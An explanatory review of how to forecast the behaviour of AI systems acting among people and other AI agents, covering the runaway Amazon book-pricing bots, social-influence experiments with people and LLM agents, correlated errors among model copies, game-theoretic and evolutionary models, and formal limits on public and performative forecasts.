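# Predicting the behaviour of AI systems among people and other AI systems

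## What can be predicted about an AI system that is not alone

An AI system in use rarely acts alone. Automated cars share roads with human drivers, and language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) pass work to people and to other language models. Developers mostly test these systems one at a time, by supplying inputs and checking the outputs. In use, some of the inputs come from others responding to the system's earlier outputs, and the group can behave in ways that did not show up in tests of its members. Research on predicting behaviour in these settings draws on game theory, economics, sociology and computer science.

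The two programs in a well-known case from April 2011 did little more than multiply. A researcher in the laboratory of the Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen went to Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at 35.54 dollars. Two sellers offered new copies, and the cheaper one cost 1,730,045.91 dollars. Eisen, in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes watching the page until the pattern became clear. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

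0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is a rise of about 27%, enough to double a price every three days. Early in the watch bordeebook's copy stood at 3,536,675.57 dollars. Eight rounds multiply that by 1.2684⁸, or about 6.7, and the result is 23.7 million dollars. The peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April was 23,698,655.93. Then, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath noticed. On 19 April its price was 106.23 dollars, and bordeebook soon followed to 134.97, still 1.27 times as much.

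Tested alone against a rival with a fixed price, neither program would have seemed odd, since profnath's would have settled 0.17% below the rival's price and bordeebook's 27% above it. Together they drove prices up because each round of repricing multiplied them by the product of the two programs' factors, which was greater than 1. Given profnath's rule, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% makes prices grow without limit, and any smaller one makes them shrink towards zero. Anyone who knew both rules could forecast the next price almost to the cent, but could not tell from the rules on which day a person would step in.

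A few terms help apply this case to other settings. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions: a person, a pricing program, a language model with tools. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the traditional model of an AI agent as a cycle in which it acts, observes what changed, updates its beliefs and decides what to do next. An agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, that turns what it observes into an action. Its response function gives the probability that it takes an action, given what it sees others doing. These probabilities were all 0 or 1 for the two pricing programs, but they are usually somewhere in between for people. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The booksellers were not in one, because neither could expect a sale at 20 million dollars and either could have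 done better by charging an ordinary price. In a mixed group, people and AI agents affect one another's results, and the group's composition is the share of each kind of agent in it.

### What a forecast can be about

"Can this system's behaviour be predicted?" has no single answer, because forecasts have different targets. The book case offers an example of each.

| Prediction target | Example | How to score the forecast |
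|---|---|---|
| One action | bordeebook's next price | Size of the error, compared with a simple baseline such as "same as yesterday" |
| The odds of an action | A 10% chance that a seller steps in tomorrow | Squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 or 0), averaged over many forecasts |
| A group average | The mean asking price of all 17 copies | Share of the variation between groups that the forecast explains |
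| A tipping point (a level beyond which a small further change moves the whole group to a different state) | Prices explode once bordeebook's markup passes 0.17% | Distance between the forecast level and the level at which trials change state |
| A bound | No copy will cost more than 1,300 dollars | Number of breaches, together with how tight the bound is |

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 on a day when nothing happens and 0.81 on a day when somebody steps in, while a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. A single day's score is almost no evidence of how good the forecaster is. Unlike the other targets, a bound is something an engineer can make true. Eisen remarks that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A ceiling of 1,000 dollars in profnath's program alone would have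 kept bordeebook's price under 1,271, with no need to forecast anything else.

A model can predict average outcomes well and single outcomes poorly, as research on Twitter cascades, the chains of reposts that follow a message, shows. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) score forecasts by R², which is 1 minus the forecast's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the mean. An R² of 1 is a perfect forecast, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. They cite an earlier model that had an R² of about 0.98 for average cascade sizes but only 0.34 for single cascades. A developer could truthfully report either number as the model's accuracy. Martin, Hofman and colleagues' own best model, built on far more data, still explained less than half of the variation between single cascades.

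Martin and colleagues also separate forecasts made before a process starts from what they call peeking, where the forecaster first watches the early stages. Peeking usually scores much better, but it amounts to claiming that something will succeed tomorrow because it is succeeding today, which is of little use to anyone deciding whether to release a system. They add that isolated predictions picked out after the event are not evidence of accuracy. The remedy is a sealed forecast, which the forecaster records with its scoring rule before anyone produces the outcome.

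### Why company makes forecasting harder

Early models of a single AI agent, as Gal and Grosz point out, treated everyone else as part of the environment. That fails when the others react. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give an example from auctions. High starting prices can lead to lower final prices, even though experiments on individuals show that a high opening figure raises a person's estimate of what an object is worth. A correct finding about individuals can therefore produce a wrong prediction about a group. People also treat machines differently from the way they treat each other. In their review *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) report that people who know they are dealing with bots cooperate less and exploit more. Data on how people respond to people are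 therefore an unreliable guide to how they will respond to an AI agent.

The others may also learn. A learning rule is how an agent changes its policy in response to past results. When several members of a group are learning, each adapts to policies that are also changing, so a response function measured in March may be out of date by June. Eisen could work out the booksellers' rules from outside in large part because the rules stayed fixed for over a week.

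Even then, Eisen could only guess why one seller, bordeebook, would set its price above the other's. Perhaps it counted on its better customer ratings. Eisen's preferred explanation was that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. Both explanations predict the same next price, but they predict different outcomes once profnath's copy sells, because bordeebook would then have nothing to deliver if it had no copy of its own. When a goal is hidden, past behaviour generally fits several possible goals, and the forecasts based on them diverge just when circumstances change. Gal and Grosz describe a milder, everyday case in which a driver-assistance system cannot determine whether a traffic warning is useful because it has no information about whether the driver plans to stop at a pharmacy.

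With AI agents there is a difficulty that human crowds have in a much weaker form, namely that many agents may be copies of one model. Forecasts of group averages rely on individual errors cancelling out. If each agent's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of N agents has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

When a group's forecasts are averaged, the variance of the error shrinks towards zero as the group grows if the members' errors are independent, but never falls below ρσ² if they are correlated, where σ² is the variance of each member's error and ρ is the correlation between any two. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this correlation by which of 50 questions agents got wrong, and found 0.68 for agents running on the same language model and 0.40 for agents on different models. Ten copies of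 one model are therefore equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters, and a million copies to no more than 1.5. Ten agents on different models are equivalent to 2.2. A market of ten honest copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) derives a similar floor for language-model agents in financial markets, where errors can also build up over time because each agent's action changes the shared state that all of them respond to next.

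Models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, according to studies reviewed in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). A count of providers therefore overstates the real diversity, and buying from several suppliers helps less than one might hope. On such shared failures, the paper cites the taxonomy of multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues (2025), among other works.

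The mix of people and AI systems also changes, as people leave a platform or a company adds more agents. One cannot predict how a mixed group will behave simply by interpolating between results from all-human and all-AI groups. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe a group-formation game in which mixed groups of people and bots did worse than groups of only people or only bots, whereas interpolation would have predicted a result in between. Finally, agents respond to published forecasts, so a forecast may defeat itself, fulfil itself or, as *FuturICT* (2011) notes, have no significant effect.

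### Measuring the unpredictability that better data cannot remove

A forecast about a group may fail because the forecaster had too little data or a poor model. It may also fail because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, in which case better data and a better model would not have been enough. Forecasters cannot tell which explanation is right from a single run, so they need to start the same situation many times and measure how much the outcomes vary.

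For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 visitors, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. The software randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine separate "worlds". In one world, visitors saw only the names of bands and songs. In the other eight, they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All counts began at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the eight worlds with counts listed the songs by popularity, which made the social signal stronger.

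A song's market share in a world is its fraction of all downloads there. The song's unpredictability is the average difference in its market share over all pairs of worlds, of which there are 28 for eight worlds. If there were only three worlds and a song got 2%, 5% and 11% of the downloads in them, the differences would be 3, 6 and 9 percentage points, and its unpredictability would be 6 points. The unpredictability of the whole market is the average over all 48 songs.

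Some spread would arise even without social influence, because different visitors like different songs. To measure this, Salganik and colleagues put about 1,400 people in the world without counts and about 700 in each of the others. They split the larger world at random into two halves of about 700, compared the halves, and repeated the split 1,000 times. Only the spread beyond this baseline is due to social influence.

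In both experiments the worlds with counts differed from one another by more than the baseline. The song "Lockdown" finished first in one world and fortieth in another, as Salganik recounts in Bit by Bit's *Create zero variable cost data*. Quality, which the experimenters measured by a song's share in the world without counts, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Listing songs by popularity instead of in a grid raised unpredictability by about half, though Salganik and Watts note that the increase is just short of the usual standard of significance (p ≈ 0.06). The ranked list clearly changed how visitors responded to popularity. With the grid, a visitor had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and 7% for one of average popularity; with the ranked list, the figures were almost 50%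 and about 5%.

A third experiment showed the same ranked list to 2,930 older and more international participants. Inequality between songs was similar to that among the teenagers, but the order of the songs changed considerably (average ranks in the two experiments correlated at 0.52). When the display changed between the first two experiments, inequality rose sharply but the order barely changed (0.93). The choice of target therefore matters, because forecasting inequality required knowing about the display, while forecasting which songs would win required knowing about the audience.

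Salganik and Watts compare the remaining spread to the roll of a die. The comparison holds only relative to what the forecaster knows at the start. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, attach this condition to every claim that an error is irreducible. Someone who knew each visitor's tastes and order of arrival might have predicted the outcome much better. Nobody running a real market knows these things, so the limit holds in practice, but it depends on the available information as well as the system.

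*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with 168,480 AI agents on 13 language models, one model per population. Each agent saw 48 song titles, chose four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Without counts, the populations were almost perfectly predictable, with a spread near zero and slightly below that of people. With counts, models that answer directly became more than twice as unpredictable as the human visitors in the original experiments. Models that reason step by step before answering were only modestly more unpredictable than the humans, and three of them were slightly less so when the list was in order of popularity. A developer who tested any of these populations only without counts would have missed how unpredictable it became with them.

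In 15 of the 16 human worlds, later downloads also followed the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones had. The AI populations showed no consistent change in that direction. The comparison with people is loose because the agents read lyrics whereas people had heard music, and Hashemi and colleagues say that a matched human experiment would be needed to attribute the difference to the kind of agent. More capable models herded less, so newer ones may do better on a task this simple. The researchers expect that harder tasks and social pressure could increase herding.

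In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave 50 AI agents fixed personas, memories and three messaging platforms, set them no goal, and ran the same world ten times. Of 37 measures of the whole world, 32 were stable from run to run. In every run the agents first wrote to many others and then settled on a few lasting partners, and in any given hour about 4% of the pairs in contact became lasting ones. It was harder to predict which pairs would last, although some of the same pairs formed again in several worlds, more often than the agents' general sociability could explain. This recurrence appeared only with the original model and set of personas, so a forecaster who changes either has to run the worlds again.

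## Models of how people and machines respond to one another

A developer can repeat a situation many times to see how much its outcomes vary, but only with a group that already exists. Forecasting how a group will behave before it is assembled requires a model of how its members respond to one another. The main kinds of model make different assumptions about the members, and their forecasts can differ widely even for a simple game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize.

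### Equilibrium and limited reasoning

Equilibrium analysis needs only the players, their possible actions and their payoffs, not data on behaviour. In the guessing game, the average cannot exceed 100, so the winning number, two-thirds of the average, cannot exceed 66.7, and there is no point in guessing higher. If all the players see this, none will guess above 66.7, so the winning number cannot exceed 44.4. The argument repeats until only 0 is left. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) counts 11 steps to reach 0 in whole numbers. When everyone guesses 0, no player gains by changing only their own guess, so this is the Nash equilibrium.

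In the economist Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, where players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, first guesses clustered near 37, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). The level-k model explains this by assuming that players reason through a limited number of steps. A level-0 player guesses at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3, and a level-2 player guesses two-thirds of that, or 22.2. A group averages 36.7 if 20% of its members are at level 0 and 80% at level 1, but also if 40% are at level 0, 30% at level 1 and 30% at level 2. Fitting the model therefore requires the individual guesses as well as their average.

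Level-k players always carry out their plan correctly. Models of noisy best response drop that assumption and let the probability of an action rise with its advantage. For two actions A and B with expected payoffs U(A) and U(B),

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × [U(A) − U(B)]))

where η measures how sensitive the player is to the difference. At η = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at a very high η the player almost always takes the better action. If all the players choose in this way and correctly allow for one another's noise, the result is a quantal response equilibrium.

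Equilibrium, level-1 and level-2 models make different predictions for one of the games in Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. Option A pays the first player 17 if the opponent chooses C and 30 if the opponent chooses D. Option B pays 34 if the opponent chooses C and 15 if the opponent chooses D. If the first player takes A, the opponent gets 20 from C and 7 from D. If the first player takes B, the opponent gets 2 either way. C is never worse than D for the opponent, and the first player's best reply to C is B, so the players are in equilibrium when they choose B and C. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is equally likely to choose C or D, and so expects an average of 23.5 points from A and 24.5 from B. If η, the player's sensitivity to payoff differences, has an illustrative value of 0.2, this player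 takes B only 55% of the time. A level-2 player with the same η expects the opponent to choose C 79% of the time and takes B 88% of the time.

### The guessing game with machines in it

Suppose that people guess 36 on average, an assumed figure close to Nagel's, and that a share s of the players are machines that guess 0. The average of the whole group is then 36(1 − s), and the winning number, two-thirds of that, is 24(1 − s). It is 24 without machines, 18 when they make up a quarter of the group and 12 when they make up half. A model fitted to people alone is wrong for any mixed group because it gives 24 at every share. Equilibrium analysis is also wrong for mixed groups because it gives 0, which is right only when all the players are these machines.

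The formula also assumes that people keep guessing 36 when machines join, which they may not. In April 2024 Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-player version for a prize of £3, first against fellow students and then against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The mean guess was 29 against people and 23 against the language models, and the share of students choosing 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 who chose 0 against the models, six cited the models' ability to reason and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. Practice may explain part of the lower mean, since the students always faced people first. Excluding the one session that opened with the three-player game, the difference shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant.

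Both language models guessed 50, so the students who expected 0 were badly wrong, but the error did not reduce their winnings. When the other two guesses are 50, a student's guess of x makes the winning number (200 + 2x)/9, which is closer to x than to 50 for every x below 50. Guesses of 0 and 49 would both win, so prizes alone would never have corrected the mistaken belief. These models are long out of date, and current ones may well guess differently, which is a reason to measure a machine's guesses before using them in a forecast.

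The table gives the winning number under five sets of assumptions. In the fourth row, people lower their guesses as soon as any machines join, to 23/29 of what they would otherwise be, the ratio that Barak and Costa-Gomes found.

| Assumption | No machines | 25% machines | 50% machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses 0 (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone guesses like people, averaging 36 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
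| People average 36, machines guess 0 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| People drop to 28.6 when machines join, machines guess 0 | 24 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| People average 36, machines guess 50 | 24 | 26.3 | 28.7 |

If the machines guess 50, adding more of them raises the winning number instead of lowering it. To pick the right row, a forecaster has to know the composition of the group, how people guess when they know about the machines, and how the machines guess when they know about the people. Developers can easily test how the machines guess. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), for instance, puts the same question to language models and changes only whether the prompt describes the opponents as humans or as AI models.

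Classical game theory gives every agent the same psychology of beliefs and desires, as *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) points out, so it hides differences between people and machines. People also treat human and AI opponents differently. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) found that people who could communicate reciprocated with a human partner but cooperated unconditionally with an AI under the same rules. When nearly everyone cooperates, however, the data are a poor basis for predicting what happens after somebody defects, because a person who would punish a defection looks the same as one who would forgive it. In the two human-AI treatments with communication, fewer than one round in six helped to tell them apart.

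### How well the models predict people in new games

Zhu and colleagues ran the largest test so far of these models on people. They generated 2,416 two-player games in which each player had two options, and collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in the United States. Each person played 20 games, always against a new opponent and without learning the results until the end. The models had to predict the share of people choosing each option in games not used to fit them.

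Zhu and colleagues report each model's completeness, which is its improvement over a coin toss as a percentage of the improvement of a neural network trained on the same data. The typical errors below are the square roots of the mean squared errors in the preprint (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | Typical error in the predicted share (percentage points) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
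| Coin toss | 30 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 40 | 22% |
| Level-1 reasoning with noise and risk aversion | 15 | 82% |
| Level-k reasoning, with a neural network setting levels and noise for each game | 10 | 97% |
| Neural network alone | 9 | 100% |

The 22% for equilibrium overstates its accuracy, because it reflects only how closely the forecasts rise and fall with people's choices. By size of error, equilibrium did worse than a coin toss, because it tends to predict a share of 0 or 100% in games where people split. One step of reasoning plus noise removes about half of the coin toss's error. Letting the noise differ between games closes most of the remaining gap. People choose more erratically when a game takes more steps to reason through, and less erratically when one equilibrium is the best outcome for both players.

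The ranking held in a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people. The typical error was about 9 points for the combination of theory and neural network, 14 for level-1 reasoning with noise and 41 for equilibrium. But the new games came from the same generator, and Zhu and colleagues caution that in real life the payoffs, the opponent's intentions and even the available strategies can be ambiguous. No machines took part either, so the predictions would be as accurate for a mixed group only to the extent that people respond to machines as they do to people.

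These figures are for group averages. Even if a forecast correctly puts the share of people who choose A at 70%, predicting A for each person is wrong three times in ten. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) trained several neural networks to predict single choices in a one-person task, where people choose between a familiar option and an uncertain one. In each person's first game, the networks were right 83% of the time when there was one choice to make and 75% when there were six. People may explore roughly at random when they have time to use what they find, and if so, a better network could not predict the random part of their choices.

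A person's choices are easier to predict when some of their other choices are known. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) inferred a person's type from their choices in several games and predicted their choice in a game left out. The error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning benchmark that had seen other people play that game, compared with 1.43 times for copying a random person and 1.73 for a uniform guess. The 1.11 figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the number of type dimensions that worked best for each game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compared its model of a novice player with human spectators of unfamiliar board games, and found that both gave about the same probability to the moves people actually made.

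Models trained to predict choices need many examples from similar situations. Theory can make up for some of the data they lack. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) reports that combining a behavioural theory with machine learning predicted individual decisions in new experimental settings better than extrapolating directly from earlier data.

### Learning from results

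The models so far describe a first encounter. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) recounts that guesses moved towards the equilibrium over Nagel's four rounds. Describing that movement requires a learning rule, and a simple one is to guess the last winning number. Under this rule, people who start at 36 then guess 24, 16 and 10.7. If half of the group are machines guessing 0, people who start at 36 instead guess 12, 4 and 1.3. In this case equilibrium analysis predicts the tenth round well but the first round poorly.

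To fit a learning rule, researchers need a record of both players' choices and rewards in every round, over many games. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) specifies this record for repeated rock-paper-scissors. A rule fitted to one opponent can fail against another, and some learning rules behave chaotically and never settle.

Q-learning is a common rule for machines. The agent keeps an estimate Q of the value of each action and, after receiving a reward r, moves the estimate for the action it took a small step towards the reward:

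Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Versions of Q-learning for longer interactions add the estimated value of the next situation to the reward. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. With the learning rate α at 0.01, one win in the guessing game raises the estimate for that guess from 0 to only 1% of the prize, and there are 101 guesses to try. A Q-learner like this would need thousands of rounds to learn what people work out in four rounds.

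Researchers who want more realistic people in such simulations often use prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains and give small probabilities too much weight. With the usual parameter values from 1992, a gain of x counts as x^0.88 and a loss of x as −2.25 × x^0.88, so a gain of 10 is worth 7.6 and a loss of 10 is worth −17.1. A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of 5.5%. Ties aside, the theory doesn't change forecasts for the guessing game, because the prize is fixed and the best guess is the one most likely to win. It changes forecasts only where the sizes of the payoffs vary.

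*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) paired Q-learning AI agents with two kinds of simulated human in seven two-player games, for 50,000 rounds a run. The "learning humans" also use Q-learning but adjust their estimates using prospect theory before choosing. The "aware humans" know the payoffs and never learn. They work out the opponent's best reply to each possible action and take the action that leads to the best result. No real people took part, and Waldner and colleagues say they do not offer a predictive model of human-AI behaviour.

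Several of the most striking results follow from how the simulated people choose. In the game of chicken, going straight earns 1 if the other player swerves and −10 if both go straight. An aware human assumes that the opponent will respond by swerving, and so goes straight. Two aware humans therefore crash in every round. Against learning agents, an aware human wins because the learners adapt and swerve. An agent with ordinary preferences and the same assumption about its opponent would behave identically, so loss aversion does not explain these results.

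Other results depend on the choice of reference point. The simulations used three rules for setting it: the agent's own recent payoffs, the opponent's recent payoffs, and the value the agent expects from the game. In the stag hunt, two players get 3 each if they hunt stag together and 1 each if they both hunt hares. When the agents had no memory of past rounds, an AI and a learning human ended up hunting stag under both rules based on recent payoffs, and hares under the rule based on expected value. A forecaster would have to know which rule real people follow even to predict whether the pair cooperates.

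Some results come from the learning process alone. Without memory, two AI agents always ended up hunting hares, although prospect theory plays no part in how they choose. In another game, built so that players with prospect-theory preferences have no ordinary equilibrium, every pairing settled on fixed actions, which Waldner and colleagues count as confirmation of the theory. But this included the pairing of two AI agents, which should have been able to reach the equilibrium of playing each action with equal probability, so the result cannot separate the effect of the preferences from the effect of noisy learning.

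Prospect theory's direct influence varied widely between games. It changed at most about 0.4% of learning humans' choices in the stag hunt without memory, but nearly half in a game known for its odd equilibria. Changes in behaviour did not always affect rewards. In matching pennies, where the equilibrium is to play each side half the time, learning humans with a memory of two rounds played one side up to 90% of the time and still earned about as much as their opponents. A forecast for that game could have been right about earnings but badly wrong about actions.

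### Populations that copy success

Evolutionary models describe whole populations in which people copy whoever is doing well. For a very large population the standard tool is the replicator equation. If a share x of the population uses a strategy that earns π, and the population as a whole earns π̄ on average, the share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(π − π̄)

so strategies that beat the average spread. Small populations need a version with chance in it, as Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, explains. The inputs are the payoffs, the starting mix of strategies and a rule for copying. Machines often enter as agents with a fixed strategy, which people can copy but which never copy anyone back.

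Copying can create a tipping point in the guessing game. Suppose people start with guesses of 50, 33.3 and 22.2 in the proportions 40, 30 and 30, copy only the winning guess and never try a new one. With few machines, 22.2 keeps winning until all the people use it. The winning number is then 14.8(1 − s), where s is the machines' share of the group. If that share is below 25%, people stay at 22.2. Above 25%, the winning number is below 11.1, which is closer to the machines' guess of 0 than to 22.2, so people begin to copy the machines. If people occasionally try a new guess, the tipping point disappears and guesses drift towards 0 at any share of machines.

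Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, studied the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of a sum and a receiver either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Their model has 100 human proposers, who offer 50% or 10%, and 100 human receivers, plus AI receivers that always refuse 10%. A person compares payoffs with a randomly chosen role model and copies with probability

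1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

where the gap is how much more the role model earns and β, the intensity of selection, is how much people care about the gap. A single AI receiver is enough to make fair offers the norm when β is 0.1. When β is 100, it takes about 58.

The formula shows why. While every proposer offers 10%, an AI receiver refuses and earns nothing, and a person who accepts earns 0.1. At β = 0.1 a person still copies the AI's refusal with a probability of 49.8%, and since the AI never changes, its strategy gradually spreads among people. At β = 100 the probability is about 1 in 22,000. Song and colleagues assumed these values of β rather than measuring them in people. The model can therefore forecast the number of machines needed only if β has been measured in the population concerned. Even then, it gives only the share of time that the population spends in each state over the very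 long run, not when a change will happen.

The best choice of AI agent for promoting cooperation can also depend on the intensity of selection, which is how readily people copy successful strategies. In a prisoner's dilemma with fixed AI strategies, *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) found that AI agents that help everyone promote more cooperation when people are slow to copy successful strategies, while agents that help only cooperators do better when people copy them quickly.

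### Simulating every agent

When members of a group differ from one another or interact only with their neighbours in a network, the equations often become too hard to solve. An agent-based simulation instead gives each member its own rule and is run many times to measure the spread of outcomes. Even in the guessing game, this spread depends on the size of the group. If individual guesses have a standard deviation of 17.3, as in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, the standard deviation of the winning number is about 6.7 in groups of three and 1.2 in groups of a hundred. A forecast of 24 that is sound for a large group could therefore miss by a wide margin in a small one.

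Such simulations need the most data: a rule for each kind of agent, a map of who meets whom, and records of real groups to check the results against. Without those records, a modeller can adjust the rules to produce almost any outcome. Changing the map alone can reverse a result. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) report in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review of groups of people and AI agents, that densely connected human groups do best on easy problems because good solutions spread fast, while sparser groups do better on hard ones because they keep more ideas under consideration. Some researchers now use language models in place of handwritten rules for people, which makes the simulated behaviour richer, but the results still need to be checked against real groups.

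Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, write that models of mixed populations usually leave out differences in how societies see machines, differences in AI agents' abilities, and changes in the laws that govern these agents. Most models also treat AI agents as independent, although one company may own and coordinate many of them. In the ultimatum game, a single update from such an owner could switch all 58 AI receivers from refusing low offers to accepting them.

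## What has been proved about the limits of prediction

Better data or a better model would improve most forecasts of how a group will behave. Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have also studied what a forecaster could not do even with a very good model. Each result depends on exact assumptions, and much of its practical value comes from knowing which of them don't hold for a real group.

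### Public forecasts

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a published forecast can defeat itself. If a forecaster announces that a road will be crowded, drivers avoid it. If the forecaster allows for this and announces light traffic, drivers crowd onto it, and further corrections don't seem to help. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a correct public forecast can still exist. Herbert Simon proved much the same for election polls, also in 1954.

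Suppose a public forecast says that a share x of drivers will take road A, and a share r(x) then takes it. The forecast comes true if r(x) = x. Such an x exists if r is continuous, meaning that it never jumps as the forecast changes gradually. The difference r(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1, because a share must lie between 0 and 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal 0 for some x from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument to any number of dimensions.

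The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. One method is to publish the last outcome as the next forecast. If r(x) = 0.9 − 0.8x, the correct forecast is 0.5 and each round multiplies the error by −0.8, so the forecasts approach 0.5. If r(x) = 1.1 − 1.2x, with shares cut off at 0 and 1, the correct forecast is still 0.5, but each round multiplies the error by −1.2. The swings grow until, from the ninth outcome on, all the drivers take the same road and switch to the other each day.

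| Drivers' reaction | Next forecast | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 − 0.8x | Last outcome | 0.600 | 0.420 | 0.564 | 0.449 | 0.541 |
| 1.1 − 1.2x | Last outcome | 0.600 | 0.380 | 0.644 | 0.327 | 0.707 |
| 1.1 − 1.2x | Halfway between last forecast and last outcome | 0.600 | 0.490 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the bottom row, the drivers react as they do in the middle row, but the forecaster corrects only half of each error and finds the right forecast within a few days. The existence of a correct forecast is easy to confuse with convergence to it. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had misunderstood their theorem to mean that a forecaster catches up with the public after a run of failures. In the middle row, a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster never catches up.

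To be right at the first attempt, a forecaster has to know r, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls these requirements stringent and doubts that public forecasters could always meet them. Measuring r takes an experiment, such as the one described later with road choices and a real warning message. Small mistakes can also matter. In a 1964 model of farm prices that Palacio-Vera discusses, prices reach equilibrium if the public forecast is perfect, but never do if it is slightly off.

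Palacio-Vera uses the term "hermits" for people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers who avoid crowds. Trackers do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even though the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome privately, because the announcement determines what people do. A good record of public forecasts in such a group is therefore stronger evidence that the forecaster influences people than that the forecaster understands how they would otherwise behave.

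The theorem also doesn't cover random outcomes, where a forecast has to be statistically correct. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied markets under uncertainty and found that such a forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Continuity is the assumption that AI agents are most likely to break. Some drivers avoid road A when 40% of traffic is forecast to take it, and others only at 70%, so a crowd of people shifts gradually. A thousand copies of one navigation agent may all switch at the same forecast. No forecast can come true if 90% of traffic takes road A whenever the forecast is 50% or less, and 10% takes it whenever the forecast is higher.

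### Calibrated forecasts that are of little use

Computer scientists call a forecast performative if it influences its own outcome. Perdomo and three colleagues introduced a framework for such forecasts in 2020, and early results in it assumed that reactions to a forecast were continuous and not too strong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that even without continuity, forecasters can be calibrated, meaning that their forecasts match outcomes on average, as long as they may sometimes choose between forecasts at random.

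In each round of the method, an algorithm adds up its past errors before making a forecast, giving more weight to those made in similar situations with similar forecasts. It raises the forecast where past ones were too low, lowers it where they were too high, and publishes the value at which these corrections balance. After the last round, the forecaster uses a rule picked at random from those rounds for each new case. The guaranteed accuracy improves with the square root of the number of rounds. If the only check is whether forecasts match outcomes overall, Perdomo's bound on the error at 95% confidence is about 8 percentage points after 10,000 rounds and 0.8 after a million. The guarantee requires that forecasts influence only the outcomes, not which cases come up, and that people react in the same way throughout.

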